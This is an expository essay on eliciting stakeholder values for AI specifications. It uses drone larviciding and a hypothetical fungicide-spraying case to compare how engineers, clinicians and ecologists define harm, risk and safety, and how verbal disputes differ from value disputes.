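# Eliciting Values for AI Systems from Stakeholders with Different Professional Vocabularies

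## What must be settled before a specification can be written

Value elicitation for AI systems means finding out from people what a system should protect, do and avoid. Developers consult users, regulators and specialists from several professions, then try to turn the answers into a specification, which states what the system must and must not do precisely enough for the system to be tested against it. Difficulties arise early because the professions use the same words to mean different things. Experts can agree to a sentence containing "harm" or "safe" and still disagree about most of the cases it covers.

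From February to July 2022, Madagascar's national malaria programme used drones to spray rice fields with *Bacillus thuringiensis israelensis* (Bti), a bacterium whose toxins kill mosquito larvae. Suppose a team had to hand such an operation to an autonomous system, and everyone agreed that it must do no harm. They could still disagree about what counts as harm. A malaria officer would include skipping a flooded field, because mosquitoes breed there and people fall ill. Doctors also count harm from inaction. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tested medical advice from AI systems, also scored the option of doing nothing and found that it carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. *Perceptions and acceptability of drone-based larviciding using Bacillus thuringiensis israelensis* (Bowen, Ranaivoharmimina and colleagues, 2026) reports, from 39 focus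 groups, that farmers in Madagascar worried about their fish, cattle and rice, and about drones crashing. An ecologist would count the loss of midges, because Bti can kill their larvae too.

Bowen and colleagues describe Bti as safe for non-target organisms. In *Effects of mosquito control using the microbial agent Bacillus thuringiensis israelensis*, Land, Bundschuh and colleagues (2023) pooled studies comparing treated with untreated ecosystems and found consistently fewer non-biting midges and crustaceans in the treated ones. Birds eat midges, and in the Camargue, in southern France, spraying cut the breeding success of house martins by 30 to 60%, according to *Mosquito Traps*, a paper on an alternative to spraying. The disagreement is partly about facts, and the evidence is incomplete. Land and colleagues had too little data to assess most other effects, and their literature search ended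 in May 2022, before the Madagascar pilot ended. But even if everyone accepted the same midge count, the team would still have to decide whether having fewer midges is a harm in itself.

Many residents called the larvicide, Bti, "poison". One explained that people there use the word for anything a project sprays on the fields, including medicine. Most participants came to think Bti was safe because they saw their animals stay healthy. An analyst who wrote "residents regard the product as poison" would have misrepresented what they meant.

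"Safe" raises a different problem, because a question about safety must specify what is safe, or safe for whom. A survey in Rwanda, *Factors affecting community participation in drone-based larviciding using Bacillus thuringiensis var. israelensis*, asked separately about crops, farmers, other organisms and the drones themselves. About 61% of respondents rated the drones very safe, but only 30% gave that rating to the larvicide's effect on organisms such as fish and frogs. A single question about whether the programme was safe would have hidden this difference. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) notes that practitioners often talk about harms without specifying to whom or to what.

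### The basic terms

The vocabulary is easier to define with an example. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) trace a care robot from principle to rule. The robot, a prototype from the ALMI project, helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help after a fall.

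| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Anyone who uses, builds or regulates a system, anyone it affects, and anyone who speaks for something it affects | The robot's user is a stakeholder, and so is her carer. |
| Value | Something people hold to be worth protecting or promoting | The user cares about her autonomy, her say over what happens to her. |
| Norm | A statement of what must, may or must not happen in given circumstances | The robot must not summon help against the user's wishes. |
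| Elicitation | Drawing out from people, by interview, workshop or task, what they want a system to protect, do or avoid | A researcher asks carers what the robot should do after a fall. |
| Operationalisation | Replacing an abstract value with something a system can detect, measure or do | The team decides that respecting autonomy after a fall means asking first. |
| Proxy | The observable thing that stands in for a value | Spoken assent stands in for autonomy. |
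| Specification | A statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to test the system against | After a fall the robot calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the user refuses. |
| Formal specification | A specification in a language with mathematically defined meaning, so that a computer can reason about it | The first half of that sentence becomes `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. |

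"Value" is the hardest of these terms to define. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) collects ten scholarly definitions. Batya Friedman and her co-authors define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers also require that people feel everyone should strive for it, not just themselves. A farmer's attachment to his own ducks meets the first definition but may not meet the second, so the choice of definition affects what an interviewer writes down.

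Engineers also often list "safety" and "security" as values. *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) instead treats them as software properties that support values, with safety supporting health and security supporting privacy. A system can have such a property without upholding the value it is meant to support. In the paper's example, designers simplify an interface for accessibility but exclude some people by removing information they depend on.

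### Validation and verification

Verification asks whether the system meets the specification. Validation asks whether the specification says what people want. The difference is easiest to see in the formula that *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gives for a correct program, here slightly simplified:

$$\forall s,t:\quad \varphi(s)\ \wedge\ (P \text{ started in } s \text{ finishes in } t)\ \Longrightarrow\ \psi(s,t)$$

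In words: whenever the program P starts in a state s that meets the assumptions φ, and finishes in a state t, the two states stand in the relation ψ. Somebody has to choose φ and ψ. Verification proves the implication, and validation asks whether φ and ψ were the right choice. No symbol in the formula represents what the stakeholders meant, so a proof of it cannot expose a mistake about that. (A program that never finishes satisfies it too. Termination needs a separate proof.)

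*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a program that is supposed to sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and someone who knows what sorting is for has to add that requirement. Amster and colleagues also assembled a benchmark that includes 182 cases in which the English requirement and the formal contract disagree, yet the verifier passes every one. The collection these cases come from required this by design, so the figure is not an error rate, but it does show that a contract can pass verification without matching the requirement.

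The account of the care robot includes both kinds of check. In one illustrative design, the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it reacts to a fall. The verification tool produces a run in which more than four minutes pass before the robot makes the call, and the engineers have to fix the robot. A worse problem was in the rule itself, which at first forbade the call whenever the user did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so a robot that obeyed the rule perfectly would have left her on the floor.

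A logic tool can find this second fault only by comparing the rule with a statement of what the robot is for, which people have to supply. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by limiting the ban to users who respond. The robot then needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the user answers.

### From first conversation to checked specification

The work takes six steps: choosing whom to ask, drawing out their values, settling terms, choosing proxies, writing formulas or rules, and checking those with the people who supplied the values. Calinescu and colleagues instead use five stages, which begin with what the robot can do and end with verifying it, and they expect teams to return to earlier stages whenever they find a problem later.

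Choosing whom to ask starts with a description of the system, because its features determine who has a stake in it. If a household robot has a camera, for example, every visitor to the house has a stake. When people are left out, their concerns are left out too. In Madagascar, rice field workers often missed the community meetings because they were working. Some affected parties, such as midges, can't take part and need people to represent them. Before the review of Bti's ecological effects began, a Swedish research council met with environmental organisations, public authorities and mosquito control associations to discuss what the review should cover.

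The selected stakeholders describe their worries and hard cases in an interview or workshop, and the researchers record what they care about, ideally in the stakeholders' own words. But Herrmann and colleagues warn that in strongly hierarchical cultures, answers pass through authority figures and lower-level users' needs go unspoken. They also complain that ethics frameworks keep converging on the same few values, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. An interviewer who starts with those values in mind may well record them instead of what the stakeholders care about.

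Settling terms turns the record into a glossary that gives each contested word one meaning, or gives each of its meanings a separate name. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes how the argument over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for criminal justice, went without one. It turned bitter partly because those involved had not made clear how they were assessing fairness.

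But a glossary can also hide a moral disagreement in a definition. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) imagines a diagnostic system that is more accurate than human doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The family judges harm by comparing what happened with that outcome, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under the better overall policy, which is to use the system. A team that writes the hospital's comparison into its definition of harm has decided the case against the family, possibly without noticing.

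Proxies have to be based on what the system can sense and do, so this step needs an inventory of those abilities as well as the glossary. The result is a list that pairs each value with something observable, but any part of the value that the proxy doesn't track is lost. Osman and d'Inverno describe an app for a mutual aid community in which fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. If volunteers who support older people used the same app, the older people would break this rule every time they needed their shopping done. That community would rather measure whether the volunteers share the work evenly.

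Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) give an ecological version in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*. An AI system estimates from images how much carbon a forest site could store, and planners optimise for carbon storage but overlook endangered species and the land uses that matter to indigenous groups. The company in their case study is hypothetical, though people do use AI for this kind of planning.

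Writing a specification means turning the norms and proxies into formulas or rules. Circumstances nobody mentioned are left out, as the unconscious user was, and many readers can no longer follow the result. Even the ethicist who argued for a norm may not recognise it. Conditions can also be lost when someone translates a rule back into English. Calinescu and colleagues, explaining how the robot will enforce the repaired fall rule, write that a guardrail prevents the emergency call unless the user assents, which, taken literally, is the rule as it stood before the repair.

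The last step is to return the rules to the people who supplied the values. They need to see the consequences, such as what the robot does when she falls and does not answer. They may then correct the rules, accept them or decide to stop, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome when stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements. Someone who approves a formula they could not follow has not checked it. Acceptance also becomes outdated, which is why Herrmann and colleagues want stakeholders to keep revising the definitions after deployment.

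### Where the approach comes from

Requirements engineers, who work out what software should do, have consulted stakeholders for decades. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that this consultation has had a different focus from the one now recommended in guidance on responsible AI, and that common practice would have to change to follow that guidance. Value sensitive design, which Friedman set out in a 1996 article, brought stakeholders' values into design work. Herrmann and colleagues think it draws values out well but leaves them largely qualitative.

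The newest source is AI safety, where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Such a system has a world model that predicts what an action will lead to, a safety specification that sets out what the system must satisfy, and a verifier that checks those predictions against the specification. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works on the verifier. It represents harm as a variable H that equals 1 when an outcome is harmful, and derives an upper bound on the probability that H = 1, which a verifier can use to check whether the risk is acceptable.

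The paper leaves the definition of H open so that its method can work with many definitions of harm. That is reasonable for a mathematics paper, but for the spraying drone, somebody still has to say whether H = 1 when the midges decline. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary software, where verification tools go unused for lack of specifications to check.

### Learning values from choices instead

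A developer might hope to skip all this by training the system on comparisons, as many AI systems are. People look at two outputs and pick the better one, and training fits a score r to their picks, so that the predicted chance of someone choosing A over B rises with r(A) − r(B). Nobody has to define harm, which is an advantage because people can often recognise a bad outcome that they could not have described beforehand. A farmer, for example, can choose between two spraying plans without learning any logic.

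The question of shared terms still arises when stakeholders choose between concrete plans. Suppose one plan sprays every field within a kilometre of the village and the other spares a marsh. The malaria officer picks the first and the ecologist picks the second. Their choices show that they disagree, but not why. They may expect different effects on the midges, which calls for a field study. They may mean different things by harm, which calls for a glossary. Or they may agree on both but weigh malaria against midges differently, which calls for negotiation.

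If the developer fits a single score to both sets of picks, the result depends on how many officers and how many ecologists they happened to recruit. The instructions also matter, because if they read "pick the less harmful plan", each person applies their own meaning of "harmful" and nobody finds out.

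## What engineers, clinicians and ecologists mean by harm and value

In a hypothetical case, a council hires a firm to spray fungicide by drone on diseased trees in a wood beside a village. The firm's engineers put the expected number of people struck by a drone over 1,000 flights at 0.01. During the programme, 3 of the village's 200 residents have asthma attacks, and the number of soil fungus species on the treated plots falls by 30%. If the council asks an engineer, a doctor and an ecologist how much harm the spraying does, it will probably get three different figures, each reasonable by the standards of the profession that gave it.

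### Engineers

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies for general and electrical engineering, published *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, for people who draft technical standards. The guide defines harm as injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a drone in the air is a hazard even if it never falls. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society".

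The engineering definition of harm includes the environment, so the wording doesn't explain why an engineer would leave out the fungi. Engineers are more likely to miss them when listing hazards, because a team that knows motors and batteries will think of motor failures and battery fires but may never think of soil.

The guide also leaves open how to combine probability with severity. The oldest method is to multiply them and add up the results, which gives the expected value of the harm:

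$$R=\sum_i p_i\,s_i$$

Here p is the probability of an outcome and s is its severity. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this definition to a 1711 paper by Abraham De Moivre, and most engineering notions of risk derive from it. The figure of 0.01 people struck could mean a 1 in 100 chance of hitting one person, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a hundred people at a village fête. Engineers who sort outcomes into bands of severity instead of adding them up may treat the second case as much worse.

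Whether 0.01 is acceptable depends on more than probability and severity. ISO/IEC also consider society's values, what is achievable, what the product has to do and what is cost-effective. For medical equipment, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), also known as ISO 14971, leaves the judgement to manufacturers, who must set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The standard contains no acceptable levels, so two makers of the same infusion pump could both follow it correctly and set different limits. ISO confirmed the standard in March 2025, so it is still current.

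Engineers also disagree among themselves about what these words mean. The British product safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, wrote its own glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*, because several definitions of "risk", "hazard" and "harm" are in use. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, covers risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration, which seems to leave out damage to the drone itself. Guide 51 would count that as damage to property.

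Definitions also change between editions of a standard. ISO 14971 used to define harm to people as physical injury or damage to health. The 2019 edition dropped the word "physical", and according to Matrix Requirements' *What are the 3 main changes in the new ISO 14971 version?*, an annex explains that data breaches can also harm people. An engineer who learned the older edition might not list leaked patient records as a harm.

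Two engineers using the same definition of harm can reach different risk estimates. The consultancy Johner Institute points out that a single failure usually leads to a series of harms, each of which meets the definition. Suppose a rotor cuts someone, the cut bleeds heavily and the person dies. The cut is more probable than the death but less severe, so the risk estimate depends on which harm the engineer records.

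### Clinicians

Medicine has several terms for harm, with different meanings. In a drug trial, an adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant's health after treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. Researchers record even a broken leg, because they don't yet know what the drug does and find out by comparing the records of people who took it with those of people who didn't. Researchers who study hospital safety usually use "adverse event" more narrowly, for injuries caused by care and not by the illness. This is close to iatrogenic harm, which means harm caused by medical care. So all three asthma attacks are adverse events in the trial sense, but in the hospital sense they only count if the spray caused them.

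The number needed to harm (NNH) is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to come to harm than would have done otherwise:

$$\text{NNH}=\frac{1}{r_{\text{treated}}-r_{\text{untreated}}}$$

The r's are the proportions of people harmed in each group. In the village, 3 of 200 is 1.5%, and 1 divided by 0.015 is about 67. This assumes that nobody would have had an attack without the spraying, which is doubtful for asthma. If 1 in 200 people in a similar, unsprayed village had an attack over the same period, the NNH would be 100. If 3 in 200 did, there would be no sign of harm. The count is also very small. Even if the unsprayed village had no attacks, a standard 95% interval for 3 in 200 runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, so the NNH could be anywhere from about 23 to about 320.

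Non-maleficence, one of the four principles of medical ethics, is the duty not to harm patients. For doctors, whether an injury counts as harm depends on whether the patient is worse off overall, and usually on whether he agreed to the risk. A surgeon who takes out an inflamed appendix has cut the patient open, which is an injury under ISO's definition, but neither of them would normally say she had harmed him unless she left a swab inside.

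Health economists need to compare harms of different kinds, and they often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health. A year in a poorer state counts for less, according to a weight q, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead:

$$\text{QALYs}=\sum_i q_i\,t_i$$

Here t is the time in years someone spends in each state. The weights often come from surveys in which members of the public judge how bad different states of health would be, so the sum already relies on values elicited from the public.

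Doctors and health economists disagree about whose benefit can offset whose harm. When a doctor treats a patient, the patient normally takes the risk and hopes to benefit. A health service that allocates money by QALYs may accept a loss to some patients for a larger gain to others. The villagers' case fits neither approach, because they breathe in the fungicide and the trees benefit. ISO defines a benefit of a medical device as a good effect on someone's health, on the management of patients or on public health, so saving a wood wouldn't count. It also leaves the decision to use a device on a particular patient outside the standard, because some of these decisions need a doctor who knows the patient's health, or the patient's own opinion. Nobody will ask the villagers or their doctors unless the council arranges it.

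### Ecologists

Ecologists measure damage against a baseline, usually the species and populations that were there before a disturbance. The International Union for Conservation of Nature has a standard for one kind of damage, the kind done by alien species, which are species that people have moved beyond their native range. In this standard, the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT), IUCN (2020) set out five levels of impact:

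- **Minimal Concern:** researchers have looked for reduced growth, reproduction or health in native individuals and found none.
- **Minor:** native individuals do worse, but their populations don't shrink.
- **Moderate:** at least one native population shrinks.
- **Major:** at least one native species disappears locally, but would come back by itself if the alien species were gone.
- **Massive:** at least one native species disappears and would not come back.

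"Come back" means within 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer. IUCN use the word "harmful" only for the top three levels.

A fungicide isn't an alien species, so the scheme applies to the drone only by analogy. If the missing fungi are actually gone from the treated area, the impact is Major or Massive, depending on whether they would return. If they have become too rare to show up in the samples, it is Moderate. The 30% figure doesn't affect the level, because losing one species is enough to set it.

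The scheme would give an absurd result for the villagers. Three people have had asthma attacks but the population hasn't shrunk, so the impact would be Minor and would not count as "harmful". No ecologist thinks this about people, and the IUCN excludes effects on human societies from the scheme. But the scheme does classify a bird's poor breeding this way, and a doctor who hears that an impact was "not harmful" would not expect individuals to have been affected like this.

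EICAT also differs from an engineer's risk assessment in how it treats later improvements. If the firm fits a better nozzle, the engineer recalculates and reports the residual risk, the risk that remains. An EICAT assessor keeps the highest impact ever recorded, even if later management has reduced it. When it is unclear whether the alien species or something else caused a decline, the assessor assumes the alien species did, whereas a clinician calculating an NNH would first want a comparison group.

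The IUCN says its definition of a deleterious impact leaves out society's judgements about whether an alien species is desirable. It does, but measuring effects on native species rather than, say, farm output is already a choice about what matters. Ecologists and officials also use "invasive" differently. In policy, an invasive species is one that threatens biodiversity, whereas in scientific papers the word usually means only that the species has spread widely and fast. A harmless plant that has spread widely and fast would usually be called invasive in a scientific paper but not in policy.

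The table compares the three professions' usual practice on five points.

| | Engineers | Clinicians | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what can suffer harm | People, property and the environment | Patients, and in public health whole populations | Native species and the communities they form |
| Baseline | The undamaged state; engineers then compare the risk with a tolerable level | What would have happened without the treatment | What lived there before the disturbance |
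| Unit | Probability combined with severity, such as expected injuries | People harmed, NNH or QALYs lost | Level of impact on individuals, populations or communities |
| Time span | The product's life, from design to disposal | The length of a trial, or a patient's remaining life | In EICAT, 10 years or three generations to judge recovery |
| Can benefits offset the harm? | Yes, when someone sets the tolerable level | Yes, usually benefits to the same patient | Not in EICAT, where the worst impact decides |

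The last row is less settled than it looks, because ISO 14971 changed its term from "risk-benefit" in the 2000 and 2007 editions to "benefit-risk" in the 2019 edition. Outsourced Pharma (2021) says the term changed because regulators felt that manufacturers were treating benefit as an afterthought.

### Value, risk and safety

"Value" can have several meanings even within a single document. ISO describes risk estimation as assigning values to the probability and severity of harm, where a value is a number or a grade. It also says that each stakeholder can place a different value on the acceptability of a risk, where a value is a weight. In Guide 51, the values of society are closer to moral standards. A doctor who asks about a patient's values wants to know what the patient hopes to get from treatment, and a hospital manager who talks about value may mean results per pound spent.

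The fullest attempt to sort out the ecological meanings is the 2022 values assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of knowledge about biodiversity. Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022), in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment*, separate broad values, such as justice or responsibility, from specific values, which are judgements about how much nature matters in a particular situation. They treat indicators, such as hectares of habitat or sums of money, as measures of value. The specific values come in three kinds, which the soil fungi can illustrate:

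- An instrumental value is a means to something else. Many fungi help trees take up nutrients, and some produce mushrooms that people can sell.
- An intrinsic value does not depend on people at all. On this view a species of fungus is worth protecting even if nobody ever finds a use for it.
- A relational value lies in what a relationship with nature means to people. If families in the village have picked mushrooms in that wood for generations, a delivery of mushrooms from a shop would not replace what they lose.

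Pascual and colleagues reviewed 1,163 valuation studies in depth and found that 74% elicited instrumental values, more than elicited either of the other kinds. They also report that the international conservation movement has tended to favour intrinsic value, sometimes at the expense of indigenous peoples and local communities who depend on the land. An ecologist consulted as a stakeholder may therefore defend the fungi without representing the people who pick the mushrooms.

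Pascual and colleagues also argue that some values have no common measure. For example, a development might bring jobs but destroy a sacred site. They say the jobs can't compensate for the site, but people can still consider the two side by side in a discussion with those affected. Fewer than 1% of the studies they reviewed did this. An engineer who wants the drone to minimise a single harm score assumes that a common measure exists, and an ecologist may object to that assumption before anyone proposes a number.

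"Risk" has a simpler ambiguity. A clinician who says that the risk is 1.5% normally means the probability of an attack, and describes its severity separately. An engineer uses "risk" to mean the combination of probability and severity. EICAT records only impacts that have already occurred somewhere, so IUCN stresses that it is not a risk assessment, which would also need an estimate of what could happen.

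"Safe" may be the riskiest of these words to use in a questionnaire. ISO/IEC note that the public often misunderstands it as protection from all hazards, and advise writers to avoid it where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The advice is good, but it is a little unfair to call the public's meaning a misunderstanding. A villager who takes "the spraying is safe" as a promise is using the word as most people do. A clinician, by contrast, may call a drug with severe side effects safe enough for cancer but not for a headache.

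| | Engineers | Clinicians | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | A number, a weight, or what society accepts | What a patient wants from treatment, or the weight of a state of health | A principle, a judgement of nature's importance, or loosely an indicator of it |
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Usually the probability alone | A forecast, which has to cover impacts that have not happened yet |
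| Safe | Free from risk that is not tolerable | Acceptable given the expected benefit to the patient | No such level in EICAT; the nearest is Minimal Concern |

The bottom right entry matters when reading an ecological report because EICAT has no category for "no impact", and it puts species that nobody has studied in a separate category, Data Deficient. A specification that lists both unstudied species and species found to cause no harm as "safe" loses this distinction.

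### What each profession would report about the drone

The engineer would probably start with the 0.01 people struck, which is one person per 100,000 flights. The figure comes from a model of how often parts fail and how many people are underneath. The asthma attacks and the lost fungi happen when the drone works perfectly, so a search for possible failures will not find them. Guide 51 also covers hazards from the intended use, so an engineer who followed it fully would look at the fungicide too, but would need a doctor and an ecologist to say what to look for.

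The clinician would report the three attacks and the NNH of about 67. She would have no reason to count fungi, and her methods would miss the falling drones because nobody has been hit. If 1,000 flights pass without anyone being hit, the count alone can rule out only rates above about 3 per 1,000 flights, which is 300 times the engineer's estimate. The village's medical records are not useful for an event this rare, so the council has to rely on the model.

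The ecologist would report the 30% fall in species. If he kept to EICAT's boundaries, he would leave out both figures about people. His choice of baseline could also change the result. Some soil fungi live on tree roots, so if the disease had killed the trees, those fungi might have disappeared too. The treated plots have lost 30% of their species compared with the wood before the spraying, but compared with an unsprayed wood full of dead trees, the loss may be smaller, or they may even have more species. Both comparisons are valid, and a clinician would make the second.

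A health economist could put the two human figures on one scale, using more invented numbers. Suppose each asthma attack cuts a person's quality of life from 0.9 to 0.5 for a week. The three attacks then cause a total loss of about 0.02 QALYs. Suppose also that anyone struck by a drone dies and would otherwise have lived another 40 years at a quality of 0.9. The expected loss is 0.01 × 40 × 0.9, or 0.36 QALYs. On this scale the risk of drone strikes is more than fifteen times as bad as the asthma, although three people have been ill and nobody has been hit. The effect on the fungi counts as zero, because no human life gets shorter or worse.

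The villagers may understand that ranking and still not accept it. ISO lists factors besides a risk's size that affect how people see it, including whether exposure is involuntary, whether the cause is man-made and whether the risk falls on a vulnerable group. All of these could apply to a child with asthma who lives beside the wood. If families pick mushrooms there, none of the three figures includes what they lose.

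So no one can yet program a rule that the drone must "minimise harm". The team could set a separate limit for each of the three figures, or combine the figures using weights that someone has to defend to the village. Either way, it needs to write down the answers to all five questions in the first table beside each figure.

### How often people choose the same word

Besides using one word for different things, as the professions above do, people use different words for the same thing. To find out whether users would guess the word a computer system expected, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. The team's simulations showed that a system that recognised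 only its designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. An earlier paper by the same team, quoted by Patrick Durusau, puts agreement between random pairs of people at 10 to 20% in areas that included cooking recipes.

The arithmetic makes this less surprising. If a share p of people chooses each word w, the chance that two people picked at random choose the same word is

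$$\sum_w p_w^2$$

Suppose 30% of people describe the effect on the fungi as "damage" and the rest divide equally among fourteen other words, at 5% each. The probability that two randomly chosen people use the same word is the sum of the squared shares, 0.09 + 0.035 = 0.125, or one in eight, even though "damage" is six times as common as any other word.

The figure in this study measures agreement between people in general, so it can't show that professions speak different languages. If any two people agree less than 20% of the time, it isn't unusual for an engineer and an ecologist to choose different words. To show that their training makes a difference, a study would have to find that two engineers agree more often than an engineer and an ecologist do. There is some evidence that sharing an occupation isn't enough to make people choose the same words. In the first experiment in *Natural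 command names and initial learning*, typists who had never used a computer varied greatly in the words they used to write instructions for correcting a text.

The remedy that Furnas and colleagues proposed also addresses a different problem. They recommended that systems accept many words for the same thing, and in a passage that Durusau quotes, they report that rich lists of alternatives can raise success rates three- to fivefold. Such lists would help a search engine find "damage" when someone types "loss", but they would not help the council's three advisers, who all said "harm" with different meanings and would have been scored as agreeing perfectly.

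The second experiment with typists is closer to their problem. The typists spent two hours learning simple text editors, and naming the commands with the most common words made little difference. Giving different names to operations that worked differently did help. This is weak evidence, because learning a text editor is very different from negotiating over a wood, but it suggests that the council should worry less about finding the most natural word for harm and more about giving separate names to the three things its advisers measured.

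## Telling disagreements about words from disagreements about values

With separate names for strikes, asthma attacks and lost fungi, the council would know what each adviser measured, but not whether the fungi matter. A glossary can end the argument between the engineer and the ecologist if they only use "harm" differently, but it hides their disagreement if the engineer thinks that soil fungi don't deserve protection. A facilitator, the person who runs the meeting, can also make the opposite mistake and spend an afternoon reconciling the values of people who already agree.

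### Banning the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Everyone agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

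In Chalmers's test, the "method of elimination", the parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not only about words, and if they can't, it was probably verbal. As a rough guide, the new sentence is part of the old dispute if reasonable people who came to agree that it is true would then agree that the old sentence is true, and likewise for false.

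Suppose the council's engineer says that the spraying does little harm, while the doctor and the ecologist say that it does serious harm. The facilitator bans "harm", "damage" and "safe" and supplies three other terms:

- **Strikes:** people hit by a drone per 1,000 flights.
- **Attacks:** asthma attacks beyond those that would have happened without the spraying.
- **Losses:** the percentage of fungus species missing from the treated plots, compared with the wood before the spraying.

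The engineer now says that expected strikes are 0.01, the doctor says there were up to three attacks, and the ecologist says that losses are 30%. These statements don't contradict each other. The engineer never denied that the fungi had declined; he just hadn't counted them. This ends the argument about whether the harm is "little" or "serious", at least in that form.

Two disagreements remain. The doctor and the engineer may disagree about whether the fungicide caused the attacks, which they could test by comparison with an unsprayed village. The ecologist thinks the council should leave part of the wood unsprayed to keep the fungi, even if more trees die there, and the engineer thinks it shouldn't. No definition will settle this second disagreement. It was part of the original dispute, because if the engineer changed his mind about leaving part of the wood unsprayed, he would probably also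 accept that the spraying does serious harm.

Chalmers excludes sentences that would settle the dispute only by settling what the word means. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet might both defer to the president of the astronomical society on what "planet" means. Finding out what the president says would then end their argument, even though the argument was about a word. Likewise, the advisers might stop arguing about "harm" if they learned that their contract defined it, but still disagree about whether to spray the whole wood.

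The ban can also reveal that people only appear to agree. An engineer who has agreed to "no serious harm" might accept a limit on strikes but reject a limit on losses.

A facilitator can repeat the test on the words in the new sentence. "Keep the fungi", for example, could mean allowing no decline or allowing no permanent loss. But people eventually run out of words. In a language whose only moral word was "good", banning it would leave people unable to state moral disagreements they still had. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English and happens only with words for especially basic concepts. "Should" is plausibly one of those words. If a facilitator bans "harm", "bad", "wrong" and "should", people may stop arguing without necessarily agreeing.

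Chalmers calls his method a heuristic because its users still have to judge whether any remaining disagreement is itself verbal. On the view that Cohnitz (2020) sets out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. A facilitator who mistakes a dispute about values for a verbal one may therefore shut it down. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who accuses philosophers of having a merely verbal dispute, since they usually choose their words carefully, and experienced specialists in other fields, such as soil ecologists, deserve the same caution.

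### Arguing over who gets the word

Words can matter even when people know they are using them differently. If the contract says that the drone must stop whenever it does serious harm, whoever defines "harm" decides when the drone stops. When the ecologist says that losing the fungi is harm and the engineer says it isn't, they may mean different things by the word and still disagree about whether the drone should stop.

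In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses the word the way they want others to use it, and the underlying question is how best to use it in that context. The negotiation is mostly tacit, and the speakers may not notice it.

Plunkett and Sundell are replying to a common argument in moral philosophy that if two people really disagree, they must mean the same thing by their words. R. M. Hare argued this way about a missionary and some islanders who all used "good" as praise, the missionary for meek people and the islanders for people who collected scalps. (Plunkett and Sundell disown the stereotype but discuss the example because it was so influential.) They reply that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about how to use it. So a facilitator can't conclude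 from an angry argument about harm that everyone means the same thing by the word, or from finding two meanings that everyone agrees about what to protect.

Plunkett and Sundell don't insist that any particular kind of moral dispute must work like this. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The wood may provide examples of both. Two ecologists who define harm identically could still disagree about whether to spray, while surveyors could negotiate over the word "plot" for convenience, with no moral question at stake.

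Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they base the best use of a word on its existing social role. This objection seems right in the ecologist's case. She wants "harm" to cover fungi because she already thinks they deserve protection, and the power of the word isn't her reason for thinking so.

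A contract can often avoid the dispute over the word "harmless" by setting separate limits for strikes, attacks and losses. This is harder in a leaflet for the village, because residents will react to the word whatever the contract says.

People may never agree on what some words mean. The philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1956 paper "Essentially Contested Concepts" introduced the idea of such concepts, with "democracy" and "art" among its examples. People use an essentially contested concept to express approval of something complex, so they can reasonably weigh its parts differently, and its use can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie also required that all sides trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they accept, and that their competition plausibly helps sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

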